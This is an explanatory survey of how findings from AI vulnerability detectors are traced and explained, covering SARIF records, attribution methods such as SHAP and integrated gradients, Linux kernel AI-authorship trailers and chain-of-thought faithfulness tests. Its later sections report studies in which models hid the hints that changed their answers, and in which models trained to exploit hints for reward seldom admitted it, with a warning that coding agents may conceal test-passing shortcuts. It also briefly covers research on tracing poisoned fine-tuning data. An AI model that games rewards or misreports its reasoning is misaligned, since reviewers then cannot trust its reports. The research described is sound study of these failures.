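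A commit is a saved version of a project in Git, the most widely used version-control system. Git calculates the commit's identifier from the project's contents and history, so the identifier shows which version of the code the tool analysed. Recording it takes almost no effort, and the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires AI assistants that look for bugs to do so. Agents and static analysers normally report a line number as well. Classifiers that score whole functions need a separate localisation method to find the relevant lines, and it often picks the wrong ones.

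A static analyser calculates the program path when it follows `len` to `memcpy`. This takes computing time and requires someone to tell the analyser which functions receive untrusted data. The analyser may also lose the path where the program chooses which function to call while running. An agent can write out a path too, but that path is generated text. An engineer can check it by sending the 200-byte name and stopping the program at each step.

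CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a public catalogue of types of software weakness. Choosing a class takes little effort, but the classes overlap. CWE-121, which covers overflows in a region of memory called the stack, fits the parser equally well, so two tools may assign different CWE numbers to the same defect.

If `store_drug_name` already has a link to REQ-17, a program can look up the requirement and the hazard automatically. Wei and colleagues add the version and location of the item at each end of a link, so that software can find both ends without help. Their method, RADIANT, uses language-model agents to generate the links. Because a learned tool produces these links, someone has to check them, but human checking is not certain to correct them. In the 2017 proceedings, Chitre, Hayes and colleagues recall an experiment that was meant to show that people improve automatically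 generated links, but whose results contradicted that expectation.

The requirement should also include the reasons for it. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (Ji, 2026) gives the example of a requirement that a vehicle stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres. Claude correctly answered that this was physically impossible, since it needs a deceleration of about 3.9 g. But the engineering model gave no source for the 10 metres, so Claude's reasoning came from its training. Ji argues that another tool could give a different answer and the record would offer no way to decide between them. Likewise, if nobody recorded why REQ-17 sets the limit at 64 bytes, an agent might "repair" the parser by enlarging the buffer.

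### The SARIF format

Much of the code-related part of this record fits an existing format. OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0* is a standard for the output of static analysers, with corrections from August 2023. OASIS, a standards organisation, designed it so that developers could combine results from many tools. A shortened SARIF result for the parser looks like this:

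```json
{
  "ruleId": "unchecked-copy-length",
  "message": { "text": "The sender controls the copy length." },
  "locations": [
    { "physicalLocation": {
        "artifactLocation": { "uri": "msg_parser.c" },
        "region": { "startLine": 45 } } }
  ],
  "codeFlows": [
    { "threadFlows": [ { "locations": [
        { "location": { "physicalLocation": {
            "artifactLocation": { "uri": "msg_parser.c" },
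            "region": { "startLine": 44 } } } },
        { "location": { "physicalLocation": {
            "artifactLocation": { "uri": "msg_parser.c" },
            "region": { "startLine": 45 } } } }
    ] } ] }
  ]
}
```

In a SARIF file, the `locations` entry shows where the defect is, and `codeFlows` lists the steps of the program path in order. GitHub's *About SARIF output* describes a fingerprint, calculated from the text around the reported line, that lets GitHub recognise the same finding in later versions even if code added higher up in the file has changed its line number. The file can also hold the code version, the tool's name and version, the weakness class and a reviewer's reason for dismissing a result.

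SARIF has no standard fields for a prompt, a temperature setting, retrieved context or training data. A tool may add its own properties, but other programs will not be able to interpret them. The `ruleId` field also suits learned tools poorly, since a classifier has no rule to name. SARIF represents a path without recording how the tool obtained it, so a plausible path invented by an agent looks the same as one from an analyser that calculated every step.

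### Why repeated runs differ

For a language model, the version and the prompt are often not enough to reproduce a finding. The model produces text one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score z, and the surrounding software converts the scores to probabilities:

```
p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / sum over all j of exp(z(j) / T)
```

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the output varies. Suppose there are two candidate tokens. One scores 2.0 and leads the agent to open `msg_parser.c`, and the other scores 1.6 and leads it to open the display code. The agent opens the parser in about 60% of runs at a temperature of 1, and in about 88% at 0.2. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

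Even at a temperature of zero, results can differ. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A supplier's server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order of the additions. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding may change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one different token can lead an agent to open different files. The supplier may also update the model or its hidden instructions without changing the model's public name.

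How much the team needs to store depends on what it wants to reproduce. To repeat a classifier's score, it needs the weights, the input, the software versions and preferably the same type of hardware. CodeBERT has about 125 million weights, which take up only roughly half a gigabyte. A model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If a model runs only on a supplier's servers, the team cannot store the weights and may lose access to the model when the supplier withdraws that version.

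The team can still log what the agent read, ran and received in return, so that an auditor can follow the original run without repeating it. Failing to reproduce a finding does not refute it. If each run has a 60% chance of finding a certain defect, two further runs will both miss it 16% of the time. To confirm the overflow itself, the engineer needs only the code version and the 200-byte name.

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind of record-keeping at Idaho National Laboratory. The team used coding agents to add two test cases to TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium moves through fusion reactors. TMAP8 follows the nuclear industry's NQA-1 quality standard. The team stored the agents' session logs with the code and linked each change to a description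 of its purpose. They claim only that developers can reconstruct the process "stochastically", using current AI tools.

The logs grew quickly, so Bhave and colleagues suggest keeping recent ones in full and compressing or simplifying older ones. They also found that AI-written summaries of the logs shortened or obscured the agent's decisions, which is a good reason to keep the originals. Because the agents sometimes ignored written project instructions in long sessions, the researchers recommend using a script to add the log automatically at every commit.

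### Tracing a finding to training examples

Data attribution estimates which training examples contributed most to an output. The most direct method is to remove one example, retrain the network and see how the output changes. Repeating this for each example in a dataset the size of BigVul would take up to 188,636 training runs.

Influence functions estimate the same effect without retraining. They use the loss, a number that measures how far an output is from the desired one:

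```
influence = g(finding)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(example)
```

Here g(example) lists how the loss on a training example changes as each weight changes, and g(finding) lists how the classifier's verdict on the parser changes. H, the Hessian matrix, describes how those rates change. A large positive result means the example pushed the classifier towards its verdict. For CodeBERT, H would have about 16 quadrillion entries, so practical methods approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a point where no small change in the weights would reduce the loss, which is rarely exactly true of large networks.

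For the parser, the result would be a ranked list of training functions. If most of the top functions have wrong labels, the team has reason to distrust the finding and can correct the data. If they all contain `memcpy` but only some lack a length check, the classifier may have learned the wrong pattern. The list can suggest such a problem but can't prove it.

Different methods may also produce different lists. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view. Someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports their claim. A team that uses attribution as evidence should therefore choose its method before seeing the results.

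Attribution may be most useful for investigating poisoned data. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents CodeTracer, which takes an insecure code completion and looks for the fine-tuning examples that caused it. Fine-tuning is extra training on a smaller, specialised dataset. The researchers tested CodeTracer on eight types of attack and three kinds of vulnerability. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code could use such a method because it has the fine-tuning examples.

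Customers of a commercial model usually can't inspect its training data, but they can sometimes test whether it was trained on a particular piece of code, as *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) describes. Many of these tests measure the probability the model assigns to the code, since a model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it was trained on. The study also examines near-copies, which make it unclear what should count as having been in the training data. Even a correct result would show only that the code was in the training data, without linking it to the finding about the parser.

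### The reviewer's decision

A reviewer's decision is the easiest link to record, but it often takes the most work to produce. The record should give the reason as well as the verdict, so that an auditor can tell whether the reviewer reproduced the crash or only read the agent's report quickly. Dismissed findings need reasons too. If a reviewer dismisses the parser finding because every caller checks the length, a later change to one of the callers should reopen it.

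Seres argues that avionics teams using an unqualified AI tool must trace everything it generates and record whether someone has reviewed it. Astra Labs sells software for this purpose, but the concern is reasonable because, without those records, an auditor cannot tell which documents the model generated and no one has reviewed.

Bhave and colleagues require an independent human reviewer and do not accept an AI as a substitute. In their first test case, the agent left out a term that was also missing from an equation in the published source, so a trace from the code to the source would have looked correct. Human review and testing exposed the error, while automated checks alone did not.

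### Marking AI-written code in version control

When an agent writes the code, the project also needs a record of which lines came from the agent. The simplest method is a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message. Claude Code adds a trailer that names Claude as co-author and identifies the model. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) used these trailers to collect 7,786,771 commits from 13 months of public activity on GitHub.

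Searching commit messages for the names of AI tools is much less reliable. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 13,617 commits that mentioned AI tools. Only 31% clearly stated that AI had generated or assisted with the code, while 68% only named a tool, as in "add Copilot support". Disclosure rules also vary between projects. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes one project that asks contributors to choose among three levels of AI involvement, but the study could not determine whether contributors follow such rules.

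A trailer covers a whole commit, which may mix human and AI work. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) notes that Git's usual history command can show that a line changed but not whether a person or an AI changed it. Several newer schemes record individual lines:

| Scheme | What it records |
|---|---|
| Agent Trace, a draft format from January 2026 | Lines by human, AI, mixed or unknown origin, with the model and related conversations |
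| Git AI | Lines that agents report having written, each linked to its prompt |
| agentdiff | Agent, model, part of the prompt and exact lines, with a digital signature |
| Birkholz and Heldt's draft of February 2026 | Who produced the code, together with a record of the session |

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) aims to work with any supplier's tools. According to SourcePulse's *agent-trace by cursor*, it also stores a fingerprint of each range of lines so that the record can follow code that moves. Git AI relies on agents to report which lines they wrote because its developers reject guessing from the style of the code. It now keeps the conversations outside the repository, partly because they may contain passwords or personal information. The signature in agentdiff lets an auditor detect later changes to a record, but it cannot show that the record was accurate to begin with. Birkholz and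 Heldt (2026) combine records of each line's origin and of the steps that led to it, both of which the pump's auditor would want.

Records attached to commits leave out mistakes that an agent made and fixed before committing, as *Between the Commits* (2026) points out. Reviewers disagree about how much of this history they want. In *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), one developer did not care whether working code came from AI, while another wanted the history to decide which parts to examine more closely.

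The Linux kernel project tried marking AI-assisted code and then gave it up. It had asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" trailer with the agent's name and model version. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled the reasons in a July 2026 mailing-list message. The project could use the trailers to find affected commits if a court ruled against a model over copyright, or if a model proved prone to a certain type of security flaw. Corbet could not say whether either use would ever prove worthwhile. About 5% of commits in the latest test version had the trailer, and Corbet thought many contributors were ignoring the rule.

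Jeff Layton, quoted in a reply by Pinchart (2026), proposed dropping the requirement because compliance was patchy, the trailers advertised commercial products and nobody had a clear use for the data. Theodore Ts'o, quoted by Chehab (2026), added that some developers use unreleased models that they may not be able to name. Corbet then circulated a patch that shortened the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM", and for a time the Linux kernel documentation specified only that.

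In October, the project dropped the trailer requirement, as Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. According to an LWN article quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter, an introductory email that is not normally part of the code's permanent history. LPAR objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code introduced a defect.

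The kernel depends on thousands of contributors whose tools it does not control. A pump manufacturer can choose which agents its engineers use and have a script reject any commit without a provenance record, so patchy compliance is a much weaker objection there. Corbet's second reason is also stronger for a pump. If researchers discover that one model version often leaves out length checks, the manufacturer can list every line that version wrote and review those lines first.

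## Do explanations show why the model made its prediction?

When a classifier gives `store_drug_name` a score of 0.93, an engineer can use an attribution method to estimate how much each part of the function contributed to the score. A language-model agent that reports the same function usually gives a few sentences of reasons instead. Either explanation may be wrong about what caused the output, even if it identifies the right line.

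### Perturbation

Perturbation is the most direct way to find out what a classifier responds to. A team changes the code, runs the classifier again and compares the scores. If blanking out the `memcpy` line lowers the parser's score from 0.93 to 0.35, while blanking out the `show_on_display` line lowers it only to 0.92, the score depends much more on the first line than on the second. Perturbation needs no access to the network's weights, so a team can use it on a commercial classifier that returns only a score.

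But removing one part at a time can mislead. If the function contained two unsafe copies and either was enough to raise the score, removing one would leave the score unchanged, and both would seem irrelevant. LIME, a popular method, instead makes many altered versions of the function, each missing a different set of tokens, and records their scores. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the score by adding up a weight for each token present. Those weights are the explanation, but they describe the formula, which may match the network poorly.

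### Shapley values

SHAP, another popular method, divides the credit by a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. The rule adds the elements of the input one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each element raises the score when it arrives:

```
credit(i) = sum over all sets S without i of
            |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ·  [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]
```

Here n is the number of elements, S is a set of elements already present, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the classifier's score when only those elements are present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the elements of S come before element i.

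Take two lines of the parser. Line A reads the length from the message, and line B calls `memcpy`. Suppose the classifier gives these scores:

| Lines present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.4 |
| B only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 |

If A is added first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4, a gain of 0.3. If it is added second, it raises the score from 0.3 to 0.8, a gain of 0.5. A's credit is the average, 0.4. B raises the score by 0.2 or 0.4, so its credit is 0.3. The two credits add up to 0.7, the difference between the score with both lines and the score with neither. Removing each line separately from the full function would give 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, which add up to 0.9 because each line would get full credit for an effect that they have only in combination.

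The exact calculation needs a score for every combination of elements, which is four scores for two lines but more than a trillion for 40 tokens. SHAP therefore uses a sample of combinations, and repeated runs may rank the tokens differently. It also has to run the network on code in which most of the tokens are blank. A network trained on complete functions may give odd scores for such input, and the credits will partly reflect them.

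The parser's defect is a missing length check, which has no tokens for SHAP to credit. SHAP can credit the lines that read `len` and call `memcpy`, but both also appear in the repaired function. The repair adds a check, and SHAP may give its tokens negative credit for lowering the score. An engineer can therefore learn more by comparing the explanations for the two versions than by reading the first one alone.

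### Gradients and attention weights

A network turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. The gradient measures how fast the score would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. A simple attribution method multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the results for each token. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every token, which takes much less computation than scoring thousands of altered copies of the input. However, the method requires access to the weights.

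Gradients can miss important tokens when the score is already close to 1. Small changes then hardly move the score, so the gradient is near zero even for the token that raised it. Integrated gradients, a method that Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, apply to code, avoids this by starting from a neutral input made of padding tokens. It moves from there to the real function in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way:

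```
credit(i) = (x(i) − x'(i)) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x(i) dα
```

Here x stands for the function's numbers, x' for those of the neutral input, and f for the score. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from neutral to real. The credits add up to the difference between the real and neutral inputs' scores, as Shapley values do, but they depend on the choice of neutral input. Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards, dividing the final score among the units in the last layer, then among those in the layer before, and so on until it reaches the tokens.

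Attention weights are another possible explanation, especially for transformers, the type of network that CodeBERT and large language models use. For each token, a transformer calculates how much information to take from every other token:

```
A = softmax( Q · Kᵀ / √d )
```

Q and K are lists of numbers that the network derives from the tokens, and d is the length of each list. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1 for each token. CodeBERT repeats the calculation in 12 parallel units, called heads, in each of its 12 layers. A tool ranks lines by adding up the weights of the tokens in each line. According to *UntrustVul* (2025), LineVul locates vulnerabilities this way.

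Reporting attention weights takes almost no extra computation, since the network already calculates them. But the weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a token raised or lowered the score, and later layers may discard what an earlier layer attended to. Pintore and colleagues warn that raw attention can also reflect a token's position or the syntax of the code.

### Subgraphs and counterfactual edits

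Some classifiers, such as IVDetect (2021), represent a program as a graph. In IVDetect, each statement is a node. Edges connect a statement that sets a value to the statements that use it, and a condition to the statements it controls. The explanation method GNNExplainer gives every edge a random weight, then adjusts the weights so that the strongest edges alone preserve as much of the original prediction as possible. For the parser, it might keep the edge from the line that reads `len` to the call to `memcpy`. This explanation is easier to interpret than a list of separate tokens because it resembles the program path in an analyser's report. However, it contains only edges that exist, so it cannot show the missing check.

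A counterfactual edit is a small change to the code that reverses the classifier's verdict. Since an edit can add code, this method can reveal a missing check. If adding `if (len > 64) return;` lowers a parser's score from 0.93 to 0.08, the classifier responds to the check, at least in this function. If rewording a comment lowers the score as much, the classifier also depends on the comment. A search that stops at the first successful edit will report only one of these dependencies.

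Testers normally use delta debugging to shrink a failing input. Applied to a code model, it deletes code for as long as the model's verdict stays the same. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for ML/DL-based Software Engineering*, the 2025 journal version of a review by Cao, Sun and colleagues, describes one such study. If the smallest fragment of the parser that the classifier still labels vulnerable is the word `memcpy`, the classifier has not learned to look for a length check.

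### Faithfulness and agreement with the defect

Researchers test these explanations in two ways, which people often confuse. A faithfulness test checks whether the model's score depends on the highlighted code. Researchers remove or change that code, measure how far the score falls, and compare the result with removing the same amount of randomly chosen code. An agreement test checks whether the highlighted lines are the ones that contain the defect. *UntrustVul* calls this agreement plausibility.

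The results can differ. Suppose a classifier flags the parser either because of the comment beside `memcpy` or because of the call itself:

| What drove the score | What the explanation highlights | Faithful? | Agrees with the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Comment | Yes | No |
| Comment | `memcpy` call | No | Yes |
| `memcpy` call | `memcpy` call | Yes | Yes |
| `memcpy` call | Comment | No | No |

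Suppose one classifier relies on a comment and another relies on the call to `memcpy`. If the explanation highlights `memcpy` for both, an engineer who sees only the highlighted code cannot tell them apart. A faithful explanation of the first classifier would highlight the comment. That looks like a failure, but the team needs it to discover the problem with the classifier. A low agreement score may therefore mean either that the explanation method misreported the classifier or that the classifier relied on the wrong code.

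Al Debeyan and colleagues reported that only 62% of the vulnerable lines had pushed LineVul towards its verdict. This figure measures how well the attributions agree with the known vulnerable lines. It is evidence about LineVul only if the attribution method was faithful.

### Experiments on classifiers

*Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) ran both tests on ten explanation methods and seven vulnerability classifiers. Most of these classifiers date from 2018 to 2021, and few teams would choose them now, but LIME, SHAP and gradient methods are still in use. The study used test programs from SARD, a public collection, and real functions from BigVul. It generated explanations only for vulnerable functions that the classifier had caught.

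For classifiers that read code as a sequence of tokens, they measured faithfulness as the average fall in the score after changing the most important tokens:

```
fidelity = average of [ f(original function) − f(changed function) ]
```

Changing the seven tokens that LIME ranked highest lowered the SySeVR classifier's score by 0.86 on SARD but only 0.22 on BigVul, which contains real code. Changing seven random tokens lowered it by 0.13 on SARD and 0.01 on BigVul. LIME had found tokens that affected SySeVR's score, but their effect was much smaller on real code.

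They also tried the opposite measurement on the graph classifiers, keeping only the highlighted nodes and checking whether the score dropped. On BigVul, randomly chosen nodes also did well on this test, so a high result was not evidence of a good explanation. A team reading a supplier's faithfulness figure should therefore ask what random highlighting would have scored.

The explanations generally matched the defects poorly. GNNExplainer's explanations of IVDetect's results on SARD scored between 74% and 92% for faithfulness, but covered between 7% and 64% of the lines that triggered the vulnerability. On BigVul, SHAP's top seven tokens for another classifier, TokenLSTM, covered 9% of the tokens in the lines that the repair had changed. Seven random tokens covered 5%, and the best possible seven would have covered 30%. The methods with the highest faithfulness scores often did not cover the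 most defect lines.

The classifier Reveal flagged two real vulnerabilities, one in the network tool tcpdump and one in curl. Cheng and colleagues then used five graph methods to explain the results. The methods produced five different explanations, and none highlighted the line that developers had changed to fix the vulnerability.

The classifiers were part of the problem. When the researchers repaired some vulnerable functions by hand, the classifiers still flagged many of them. The classifiers raised fewer false alarms on the dataset's own repairs, which suggests that they had learned what those repairs usually look like instead of what makes a function safe. Even a perfectly faithful explanation could not point to the cause of a vulnerability if the classifier never used that cause to make its prediction.

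*Can explainability and deep-learning be used for localizing vulnerabilities in source code?* (Marchetto, 2024), a University of Trento study, reached similar results with Java code. Marchetto trained two classifiers, VulDeePecker and JavaBert, on 20,155 functions, of which 12% were vulnerable. VulDeePecker uses an older type of network that reads tokens in order, and JavaBert is a transformer. Marchetto then ran SHAP on 500 test functions and selected the statements with the highest credits.

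| | VulDeePecker | JavaBert |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for finding vulnerable functions | 60% | 88% |
| F1 for finding vulnerable statements | 25–29% | 39–41% |
| Balanced accuracy for statements (chance is 50%) | 51–53% | 51–56% |

JavaBert was good at choosing functions but barely better than chance at choosing statements. The tokens ranked most important were mainly brackets and keywords. For VulDeePecker, `public` and an opening bracket were among the ten most important tokens in 99% of functions. Marchetto also found that a completely blanked-out function often scored around 0.9, so the real tokens could add little.

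The selected statements were on average within nine statements of the vulnerable ones, and Marchetto sees some promise in this. However, the method selected about half of each function's statements with JavaBert and up to 69% with VulDeePecker, so some were bound to be near a vulnerable one. Marchetto also counted a statement as vulnerable only if the repair removed it. The pump's repair only adds a check, so by that rule `store_drug_name` has no vulnerable statement.

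Newer transformer classifiers are still influenced by lines that are not vulnerable. Pintore and colleagues found this consistently across several classifiers and datasets. For example, a CodeBERT classifier classified one BigVul function correctly because of lines 3 and 5, although the vulnerable line was line 4. The study identified influential lines using attention, integrated gradients and a refined form of relevance propagation, then compared them with the vulnerable lines. Its measure, Detection Alignment, is based on the number of lines in both sets divided by the number in either, with more weight for lines that influenced the score more.

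Other tools use a model trained to generate the faulty lines directly. LocVul matches each generated line to the closest line in the source code, because a generative model may write a line that the function does not contain. *X-LocVul* (2026) examines separately how often the generated text differs from the source and whether replacing it with a real line makes the answer more accurate. Correctly identifying the faulty line would help an engineer repair the parser, but it would not explain the classifier's output of 0.93, because the localisation step chose the line and the classifier may have relied on something else.

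### Testing written reasoning

Language models often write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps appear to show how the model reached its answer. Researchers test whether they do, mainly by changing the prompt or the steps themselves.

In a hint test, researchers ask the model the same question twice, adding a hint the second time. For the pump, the hint could be a note that a senior engineer has already approved `store_drug_name`. If the verdict changes from "vulnerable" to "safe" but the reasoning discusses only buffer sizes, the reasoning omits something that changed the verdict. A model can pass this test and still omit other influences, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

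In the other type of test, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then let the model continue to an answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the steps they changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts experiments of this kind on older Claude models, which found that how much the models depended on their reasoning varied widely between tasks.

In a 2025 hint test by Chen and colleagues, which Young also summarises, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation is no safer to rely on than a short one. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to teach models to exploit hints for reward, and the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Suppliers train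 coding agents in a similar way, so an agent that has learned a shortcut for passing tests may not mention it in its reasoning.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, including DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 498 general-knowledge and science questions once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The least faithful model mentioned the hint in 39.7% of its influenced answers, and the most faithful in 89.9%. The type of training and the model's family predicted how often a model mentioned the hints better than its size did.

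How often researchers found mentions of the hint also depended heavily on where they looked. A keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the models' intermediate reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. An agent's report to an engineer corresponds to the final answer, so a team that keeps only the report may lose the text that mentions what influenced the agent. These percentages are approximate, and in related work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three ways of deciding whether a model had mentioned the hint gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

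These tests used multiple-choice questions unrelated to source code, but hints also affect security verdicts. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiments, a sentence about an earlier analysis raised the share of functions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged by about 30 percentage points. To run the hint test on vulnerabilities, researchers would count how often the model's report mentioned that sentence.

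### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

The main 2026 experiments on written vulnerability reports measure whether the stated reason is true of the code, which is a form of agreement with the defect, rather than whether it is faithful to the model. A true reason may still not be why the model made its prediction. Checking whether it is true is still useful, because a false reason can send an engineer to the wrong line.

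*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao et al., 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model correctly flagged a function in which a call to `strncpy` could read past the end of a buffer. But it named a later call to `sprintf` as the cause and described the faulty `strncpy` call as good practice. A developer who followed the model's report would have fixed the wrong call.

In a test of how often language models reach a correct verdict for a wrong reason, ten models judged whether code was vulnerable, using 114 known vulnerabilities and the repaired version of each. GPT-5 compared every cause the models stated with one that human experts had verified, and its judgements matched the experts' in about 95% of a sample. Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) had a wrong reason. Telling the models which class of weakness to look for reduced this proportion from 34.6% to 26.1%. In fewer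 than 30% of responses, the models reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable version and its repair.

Lu and colleagues then took 100 small test programs and changed their appearance without changing the defect, for example by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. They calculated an F1 score that counted a finding only if its reason was right. With the basic prompt, the models' average score fell from about 53% to 27%. Many of the correct reasons had evidently depended on how the code looked. Across the experiments, the most common errors were misreading the code and ignoring evidence against the conclusion, such as an existing check. The models invented variables or functions less often, particularly the stronger models.

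All ten models now have successors. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 64 functions with a use-after-free defect and their repaired versions. A use-after-free occurs when a program uses memory it has already released. The models gave the right verdict on 46% to 60% of the functions but identified the correct type of defect in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable ones.

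Two security experts read the explanations. Between 19% and 34% contained claims that nobody could verify from the supplied code, such as what another function does. Sonnet 5 supported 44% of its answers with outside knowledge, such as a published vulnerability, and 61% of those outside claims were wrong. The paper's detailed results do not directly support the figure in its abstract that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, because they count other things.

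Hu and colleagues also illustrate how a comment can mislead a model. One function removes an entry from an index, releases the entry's memory and then writes the entry's name to a log, which is the real error. An outdated comment suggests that removing the entry from the index also releases its memory. The model relied on this comment and reported a use-after-free several lines too early. A second model judged the explanation and accepted it.

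The proposed remedy, VERA, makes the model fill in a structured record of every pointer, allocation, release and use. A conventional program then checks most of the record against the source code. In tests on six models, VERA found errors as often in records with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones. For example, 39% of the records in each group had an incorrect sequence of memory states. An engineer therefore cannot treat a flaw in the reasoning as a sign that the finding is a false alarm.

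When a language model evaluated ordinary prose explanations of the same functions, it reported no error in 86.8% of the cases in which VERA had found one. However, VERA and the language model checked different texts, and filling in a strict form may itself cause errors. VERA also relies on a language model for two of its eight checks, and those two missed many planted errors. One of them looks for assumptions that the code does not support, a fault that the experts commonly found in their review.

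Explanations received much higher ratings in two other 2026 studies. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, two reviewers rated 210 explanations that GPT-5.4 had written about 30 functions. One reviewer judged 205 of them fully correct, and the other 209. For the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, the two counts were 122 and 138. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* reports that 93.6% of the ratings of Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations were the maximum score.

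The studies differ in both their models and their questions. Lu and colleagues required the model to name the documented cause of a particular vulnerability. The reviewers of GPT-5.4's explanations judged whether the statements were factually correct. An explanation can meet that standard without identifying the function's defect. For the pump, the sentence "this function copies a name into a 64-byte buffer" is true but would not help anyone find the missing check.

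*DREA* (2026) proposes a measure that makes the distinction visible, the Lucky Hit Rate:

```
Lucky Hit Rate = correctly flagged functions with inaccurate reasoning
                 / all correctly flagged functions
```

If a tool correctly flags 90 functions but gives the wrong cause for 27 of them, its Lucky Hit Rate is 30%. An explanation also counts as wrong if it describes a plausible vulnerability other than the documented one, so some of these "lucky hits" could be new discoveries.

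### Reading a model's internal features

Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on the model's own explanation by examining the numbers inside the network as it processes code. This is difficult because networks represent more concepts than they have units, so one unit usually responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a unit that might respond to Python syntax, academic citations, web requests and Korean text.

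A sparse autoencoder separates them. It is a second, smaller network that converts the numbers from one layer into a much longer list in which most entries are zero:

```
a(x) = JumpReLU( x · W + b )
```

Here x holds the layer's numbers, and W and b are weights the autoencoder learned in training. JumpReLU sets every result below a threshold to zero. In this study, the new list is eight times as long as the original, so a layer with 2,000 numbers would produce 16,000 possible features. Researchers look at which inputs activate each feature and try to give it a meaning. They can then switch a feature off or strengthen it to see whether the output changes.

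Applying this to the parser could give stronger evidence than any method above. Suppose one feature became active whenever code copied data without checking its length, and switching it off removed the finding. The engineer would have good reason to believe the model had responded to the missing check, even though a missing check has no token. The feature may still account for only part of the verdict, and its label is a person's interpretation of the examples that activate it.

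Research on code models is at an earlier stage. It mostly shows what kind of information a model holds, such as whether two tokens belong to the same syntactic structure. *From Black-Box to Glass-Box* (Le and Le) summarises studies that found code models strong at recognising syntactic patterns and weaker at logic and numbers. This is useful to know before relying on a model to check whether a 65-byte name fits into a 64-byte buffer, but it does not explain an individual finding. The method also requires access to the network's internal values, which suppliers of closed commercial models do not usually give customers.

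### How often researchers test faithfulness

Many studies of explanations for development tools never test whether the explanations are faithful. Of the 108 papers that Cao and colleagues reviewed, 34 evaluated explanations only through examples or user studies, and 31 had no applicable evaluation. The other 43 used measurements but did not necessarily measure faithfulness.

Among the measurements that at least two papers used, those for faithfulness appear in eight papers and those for agreement with existing knowledge appear in 20. The count of eight may be too high, because one of the faithfulness measurements compares the rankings from different explanation methods, and two methods can agree while both misrepresent the model.

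Le and Le searched three digital libraries in January 2026 and selected 59 studies of explainable AI in software development. They found that none had fully carried out causal tests of faithfulness.

| Type of model | Studies | Faithfulness partly tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 37 | 4 (11%) | 33 |
| Other models | 22 | 12 (55%) | 10 |
| All | 59 | 16 (27%) | 43 |

Their "language models" include small ones such as BERT and large ones such as GPT-4. None of the three studies that examined models' internal workings tested faithfulness, even partly. Testing is therefore least common for the models whose explanations are the most fluent. This may be partly because the established deletion tests for attribution methods need a list of tokens to delete, which a written explanation doesn't provide.

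### Does an unfaithful explanation matter?

An unfaithful explanation can still point to a real defect. If an agent reports that the sender controls `len` and that nothing limits it to 64, the engineer can check this by reading the code and sending a 200-byte name. The overflow is real whether the agent found it by following the data or flagged it because the code contains the word `memcpy`. Young describes a similar argument by Baker and colleagues that a model's written reasoning can be informative for monitoring even if it doesn't exactly match the model's internal computation.

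*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares attribution methods for image classifiers in three practical tasks. Some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores were among the least useful to people, and the scores predicted usefulness poorly. The study did not test code, but its results are a reason to measure usefulness directly.

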